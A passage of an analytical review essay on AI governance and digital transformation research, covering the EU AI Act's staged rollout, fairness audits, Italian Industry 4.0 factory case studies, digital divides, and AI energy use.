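The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for others that could seriously affect people, such as selecting job applicants. It moves Europe towards the binding rules that Koniakou wanted, although she warned that new regulation would not necessarily protect human rights well enough.

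The duties take effect in stages. Those for general-purpose AI, models that can do many different tasks, began in summer 2025. That October, BSA (2025), a trade group for software companies, complained that detailed guidance had arrived only weeks earlier and that many EU countries had not yet named the authorities responsible for the Act. The Commission insisted that there would be "no stopping the clock".

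BSA's members have an interest in lighter rules, but supporters of the Act have just as much reason to worry about missing authorities. Until an authority can investigate and fine a company, a legal duty works much like an ethics code. The delay also gives limited support to the case for voluntary governance. A company that already knew which AI systems it used, and who was responsible for each, could prepare for the Act before the guidance arrived, while one that had waited for the law had only a few weeks.

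### Do audits work?

Auditing, which the February 2023 editors wanted researchers to study, could support either voluntary governance or binding rules. A company can hire an auditor to check whether it follows its own code, or a regulator can require an audit to check whether the company obeys the law. The University of Turku group thinks auditing could help put principles into practice, but only if auditors have suitable methods and measures. In one paper, the group considers whether auditors could borrow from the analyses investors use to judge a company's environmental, social and governance record.

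Measuring fairness is a serious difficulty. The British auditing specialist whom the Turku group interviewed called it "almost meaningless" to say only that a system must be fair, because such principles were too ambiguous to apply. An auditor must first choose a definition of fairness, and a system may pass under one definition and fail under another. Paired CVs with different birth dates would easily have revealed the age limit in the iTutorGroup software. A bias that appears only when age combines with another factor, such as a gap in employment, is harder to find.

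*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), an industry case study, explains that AI can help doctors with diagnosis and speed up drug discovery, but can also expose people to discrimination and violations of privacy. A case study is a good way to learn how an audit proceeds and where it runs into difficulty, but learning whether audits reduce harm requires comparing audited systems with similar unaudited ones.

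Even a competent audit may change nothing if the company pays the auditor and owns the report, because the company can keep bad results private. It may also choose an auditor who asks easy questions. A law could require publication or give a regulator access to the report, but the regulator would still need staff who understood it. Voluntary audits are probably most useful when a company already wants to find its mistakes, and they offer the least protection when it does not.

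### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Hiring tools would make a good test, because researchers can measure discrimination directly with paired CVs. The researchers would need to choose the tools at random and obtain them as ordinary customers. Otherwise, the companies most confident in their products would be the most likely to take part.

The researchers could test each tool before and after a legal duty took effect and compare it with tools sold where there was no such duty. They would also note which companies had serious governance of their own, such as regular testing and someone with the power to stop a release. If discrimination fell about as much at well-governed companies without a legal duty as at companies with one, that would be strong evidence for voluntary governance, at least in hiring. If it fell only where the law applied, Koniakou's side would have the better case.

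The AI Act's uneven start could help researchers separate the effect of the law from the effect of its enforcement. They could compare countries that already had a working authority with those that did not. If tools improved only where an authority was active, the threat of punishment would be the likely reason. The comparison would need to exclude tools sold in the same form everywhere, because a fix made for one country's regulator would improve them in every other country too.

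## Whether digital transformation makes society more sustainable

Besides good governance, which might stop AI from harming people, the editors want companies to profit from digital technology in ways that also help society and the environment. This can go wrong if only the company gains, or if one group benefits at another's expense. In the June 2023 issue, a study of four Italian factories tests the idea most directly.

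### Four Italian factories

In *Industry 4.0 Technologies in Flexible Manufacturing for Sustainable Organizational Value*, Margherita and Braccini (2020) studied four medium-sized manufacturers that had introduced robots, sensors or digital tracking. They spent about three hours at each firm in 2019, watching the production lines and interviewing managers and a few workers. They judged the results by the "triple bottom line", which counts a company's social and environmental effects as well as its economic ones.

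The ceramics firm made the most striking gains. Its workers used to carry heavy loads, work in the heat of an oven at about 1,200 degrees and breathe in chalk dust. Robot arms and self-driving forklifts now do much of this work, while the workers supervise and adjust the machines. The share of defective pieces fell from 30% to 9%, and output rose by 30%.

These two figures may describe the same improvement. Out of every 100 pieces it makes, the firm could once sell 70 and can now sell 91, which is 30% more. If it still makes the same number of pieces with the same energy, each piece sold takes about 23% less energy. The business would benefit, but the factory's total energy use would not have fallen, so the environment would benefit only if the extra pieces replaced some that another factory would have made.

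Margherita and Braccini do not report how much energy the factory used, so this remains a guess. Their environmental evidence comes mostly from managers, company websites and web articles. The ceramics firm reuses heat from its oven to dry moulds, for example, and the kitchen maker gets more parts out of each wooden panel. The researchers acknowledge that they collected less evidence about the environment than about profits and workers.

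They do give the size of each workforce, from the companies' annual accounts.

| Firm's product | Workers in 2012 | Workers in 2018 | Sales in 2012 (million euros) | Sales in 2018 (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitary ceramics | 284 | 223 | 35.5 | 45.9 |
| Kitchens | 159 | 203 | 74.1 | 106.9 |
| Leather goods | 96 | 90 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| Orthopaedic prostheses | 61 | 99 | 13.7 | 17.0 |

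Together, the four firms had 600 workers in 2012 and 615 in 2018, but the technology may have had little effect on these numbers. The ceramics firm lost most of its 61 jobs before 2015, when the researchers say its transformation began. The prosthesis maker added 38 workers, but 36 of them had joined by 2017, the year it adopted its new system.

Margherita and Braccini report that all four firms adopted the technology successfully without eliminating jobs. Four cases can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens, so the researchers go too far when they say their work contradicts earlier research that linked these technologies to job losses.

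Workers can lose out even when a firm's headcount stays steady. The ceramics firm let workers leave if they did not want to learn new skills, and the researchers write that the employees of growing firms "are not the same employees that were in the company before". The researchers interviewed workers who had stayed but none who had left.

The workers who stayed had safer and more varied work, but their managers could watch them more closely. At the leather firm, screens show a green smiley face when production is on target and a red one when it is not. Managers use the data to find slow workers and offer them training or discuss the pace of work, and good performers get extra pay. The researchers think the system reduces the stress of disputes about performance, but some workers might prefer occasional disputes to a permanent record of how long they take over each task.

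Margherita and Braccini conclude that everyone can benefit if managers take a "worker-centric" approach, which includes retraining people and letting them improve how the machines work. They did not compare these firms with any that used similar machines to replace workers, so the conclusion is plausible but untested. They also warn that AI could take over the decisions that make the new jobs worthwhile. The editors would recommend partnerships between people and AI, but companies would still have to choose these partnerships even when full automation was cheaper.

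### Benefits outside the factory

Smart mobility services use data and apps to help people plan and combine journeys, which usually requires several organisations to work together. In *Smart Mobility*, Schulz, Gewald and colleagues (2023) used activity theory to study the obstacles to this cooperation. The theory treats work as a system of people, tools and rules. Tensions within or between such systems, which the theory calls contradictions, can push people to change them. The researchers found that obstacles led the parties to adapt, and that the parties eventually formed a relationship in which they created value together.

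This is encouraging for the editors because it suggests that early conflict need not end cooperation. But a partnership can work well for its members and still be bad for the city. For example, an app might make shared cars so convenient that people stop taking the bus, which would please the provider and its customers but make traffic worse. The Technical University of Munich's record of the paper links it to the SDG on sustainable cities. That fairly describes the paper's subject, but it isn't evidence of an effect on cities' sustainability.

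People also differ in how much they can gain from digital services. In *Bridging Digital Divides*, Vassilakopoulou and Hustad (2021) reviewed research on this problem in countries with advanced economies. Both work at the University of Agder, as Pappas does. They found 136 articles and conference papers from 2010 to 2020 and narrowed them to 33 empirical studies.

In these countries, most people can now get online, apart from some marginalised groups. But they still differ in skills, motivation and the help they get from others, and these differences largely follow existing inequalities in income and education. A city that moves benefit applications online could save money and shorten queues, yet make life harder for an elderly resident who has a smartphone but cannot complete the form. Vassilakopoulou and Hustad describe remedies in public policy, training and designs tailored to particular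 groups, and want researchers to examine critically whether these work.

Their review leaves out developing countries, where internet access is still a problem. They note that in 2019, only 19% of people in the least developed countries were online, compared with nearly 87% in developed countries. Fan and colleagues used data from 62 countries to project digital transformation in different climate scenarios. In some scenarios, they expect the gap to last, with up to 45% of the population they assessed still living in countries with relatively little digital transformation by mid-century.

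A technology can also be useful without being acceptable to the public. In the issue that Pappas and colleagues edited, Carlos Ferreira, Alessandro Merendino and Maureen Meadows discuss big data in terms of disruption and legitimacy. Legitimacy broadly means that people accept something as right and proper. Suppose a hospital sells anonymised patient records and spends the money on better care. The buyer and the patients both gain, but the patients may still object that nobody asked for their consent.

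Salih Tutun, Marina Johnson and colleagues write about an AI system that predicts mental health disorders to support decisions, which gives their paper a clearer social purpose than most in the issue. But even accurate predictions may not make people healthier. If 100 out of 1,000 people have a disorder, a system that is right about 90% of people with a disorder and 90% of people without one would correctly flag 90 people and wrongly flag another 90. Half of the people it flagged would be healthy, so a clinic would need enough staff to tell the two groups apart and treat those who are ill. The best evidence of social value would be better health among patients at clinics that use the system than at similar clinics that do not.

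### The rest of the issue

The issue has eleven other papers besides these five and Merhi's study of barriers to responsible AI. Judging by their titles, roughly half are on organisations and cover subjects such as digital innovation, knowledge transfer and social media marketing between businesses. Most of the others are on users, including people with smart homes and tourists who try virtual reality. These subjects have more to do with digital transformation than with a sustainable society.

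Only one of the seventeen titles, Margherita and Braccini's, mentions sustainability, and four mention AI. Titles can be misleading, since Vassilakopoulou and Hustad list sustainability as a keyword and want researchers to connect it with work on digital divides. Still, the issue is better evidence of what IS researchers study than of whether digital transformation makes society more sustainable.

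### Good outcomes and responsible processes

Zimmer and colleagues cite the June 2023 editorial as an example of work that treats digital transformation as a way to improve society or the environment. They argue that whether such improvements make a transformation responsible depends on both the outcome and the process.

Zimmer and colleagues argue that companies usually judge digital projects by measures such as revenue and new customers, which mainly reflect their duties to shareholders. They propose using the SDGs and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead. A company could never ask everyone its technology might affect, so it needs a standard that already exists and that it did not choose to suit itself.

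Zimmer and colleagues say these documents have democratic or legal legitimacy. This argument is stronger in some countries than in others, since many governments that adopted the SDGs were not democratic. Zimmer and colleagues also accept that people who agree on principles may disagree about how to achieve them.

In a responsible process, the people with a stake in a project agree on criteria, check the results regularly and change course if necessary. Regular checks are needed because many organisations adapt a technology after its release and nobody fully controls what happens next. Sometimes every option does some harm. An environmental charity, for example, may need digital services to campaign against climate change even though those services produce emissions. Zimmer and colleagues would have the charity choose the option that conflicts least with its agreed values and be open about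 the compromise.

Cooperation is central to the editors' case, so they could reply that they also care about process. But people can cooperate on a project without ever checking what it did. Regular checks are the most useful thing Zimmer and colleagues add. Their paper does not settle who decides when participants disagree, and it lists how to negotiate among stakeholders as a question for future research.

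### Trade-offs

Christ (2025), in *Responsible Digital Transformation*, argues that researchers who combine digital transformation with corporate responsibility have neglected the need to balance trade-offs. Digital transformation can be compatible with corporate responsibility, as when it saves energy, but it can also widen social divides. For example, a bank that replaces its branches with an app may save money and energy on heating but cut off customers who cannot use the app.

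The editors' best reply is that they ask for systematic approaches covering several dimensions of sustainability. A bank that followed this advice would notice the customers it was about to lose, but it would not know how much energy it had to save to justify losing them, or whether any amount would be enough.

The idea of shared value does not help here because it covers only activities that both make a profit and benefit society. A company can truthfully describe ten such projects in its annual report and leave out an eleventh that made money by harming the public. Christ looks for an answer in corporate governance, the way companies direct and control themselves. Before approving a digital project, a board could require managers to name who is likely to lose from it. This would make trade-offs harder to ignore, although a board that answers mainly to shareholders might still approve the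 project.

### Frameworks for digital responsibility

In *Digital Responsibility*, Trier, Kundisch and colleagues (2023) divide responsibility among individuals, companies and the state. Individuals should treat others fairly online and think about which data to share. Companies should give users control over their data and make AI decisions understandable, while governments should provide suitable laws and make sure people can take part in digital life. This is simpler than the DTS model, which has five kinds of actor, and clearer about which duties each party has and to whom.

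The researchers examined more than 20 publications and derived eight principles, including sustainability, privacy, transparency and fairness. They combined these with seven areas of IS research and the three levels of responsibility to form a "DR cube", which has 168 possible combinations. In the literature they reviewed, four of the principles, including sustainability, applied only to companies and governments, so there was little about individual choices such as buying a new phone every year.

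The cube can help researchers find neglected subjects. Trier and colleagues recognise that transparency can conflict with both privacy and profit, but they do not rank the principles, so a company cannot use the cube to decide what to do when principles clash.

In 2025, the *Journal of the Association for Information Systems* published a special issue on the social, ethical and ecological implications of digital responsibility. According to the University of Hamburg (2025), the lead article presents a framework for investigating digital responsibility and identifies forms it could take in research and practice. Like the cube, this framework mainly organises research. The issue's title gives ecology the same prominence as social and ethical questions, whereas sustainability is one of eight principles in the cube.

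According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *New Paper Published* (2025), Isabella Urban and Ralf Plattfaut have gone beyond frameworks by studying responsibility in an actual nationwide digital transformation. They conclude that responsibility plays a prime role in such changes, but this doesn't establish whether the country became more sustainable.

### The energy AI uses

Digital technology helps the environment overall only if it saves more than it consumes. Trier and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI produced 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide when it trained GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. They compare this to more than 500 economy-class flights from Frankfurt to New York.

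They add that using a model causes only a fraction of the emissions of training it. For a popular service, however, the total emissions from use could still exceed those from training. If each answer caused one hundred-millionth of the training emissions, use would overtake training after 100 million answers.

Trier and colleagues also say, without giving a source, that data centres use about 3% of the world's electricity. That figure covers all data centres, including those that store emails and stream films, and GPT-3 dates from 2020, so neither number is a good guide to what AI uses now. A company that wants to know whether its AI system saves energy would do better to ask its supplier how much electricity the system uses and compare that with the savings.

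### Later work on the SDGs

*Sustainable Development Through Technological Innovations and Data Analytics*, an editorial by Harfouche, Merhi and colleagues in *Information Systems Frontiers* from 2024 or later, presents a four-layer framework for the SDGs. The framework starts with the people involved and their circumstances, then moves through policies and technology to actions and results. Feedback connects the layers, so a government or company can change its approach when results are poor.

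The editors write that they selected eight articles, but they describe nine. Some address environmental problems more directly than most of the June 2023 papers. Elhathat and colleagues designed a system to track greenhouse gas emissions from groundnuts in Senegal, from the field to shipping. McCarthy and colleagues worked with 25 energy experts on design principles for digital platforms that help households save energy. Both are useful steps, but neither is a measured reduction in emissions or energy use.

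Other articles are still mainly about business results. Babalghaith and Aljarallah surveyed 233 small and medium-sized Saudi companies and linked their use of big data to their financial, market and process performance. Fosso Wamba and colleagues, including Pappas, studied how AI capability affects a firm's performance. Harfouche and colleagues connected that paper to the goals on industry and responsible consumption. But a firm can perform better by selling more, which may not make consumption more responsible.

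Kotlarsky, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Sustainability and Information Systems Research*, doubt that improving existing systems is enough. They want IS researchers to study how societies can imagine and build futures that last for generations, and they found that the four papers in their own special issue left a gap in this area. In transport, this would mean asking how people could live with fewer cars, as well as how an app could put more passengers in the cars they have. The broader question is worthwhile, but its answers would be even harder to test.

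### How researchers cite the editorials

In late August 2026, a Saudi university record listed 156 Scopus citations for the June 2023 editorial by Pappas and colleagues, up from 110 in an earlier version. Zimmer and colleagues cite it alongside other papers as an example of a growing literature, but do not rely on it for evidence. Harfouche and colleagues cite the February 2023 editorial and Merhi's paper, but not the June editorial, although its subject is close to theirs.

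Vassilakopoulou and Hustad cite the 2018 editorial, together with a United Nations publication, for the claim that digital resources are key to making societies sustainable. But the editors wrote that the social value of big data was still unclear, so a reader who sees only the citation may think the claim has more evidence behind it than it does. The citation is also somewhat circular, because Vassilakopoulou and Hustad's review then appeared in an issue that Pappas and his colleagues edited on the same theme.

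### A better test

Researchers could learn much more about factories if they chose which ones to study before anyone knew how the technology would turn out. Margherita and Braccini note that most government programmes help companies buy such technology through tax cuts and cheap credit. If a programme had more applicants than it could fund, the government could choose among them by lottery. The winners and losers would be similar at the start, so later differences between them would probably be due to the technology.

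The researchers would need to measure total energy, water and waste, including the electricity that outside data centres use for each factory. Measuring energy per product would not be enough, because a factory can become more efficient and still use more energy as it grows. The researchers should also follow workers who leave. If the winners made more profit and used less energy in total, and their current and former workers did at least as well as those at the other factories, the case for shared value would be much stronger. If profits rose while former workers ended up in worse jobs, the results would instead support Christ's concern about trade-offs.

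Even this would not settle the question for society as a whole. A factory that wins a subsidy may take customers from one that does not, so some of its new jobs may have moved from another town. The researchers would also have to compare whole regions, ideally by offering the subsidy in some regions several years before others.
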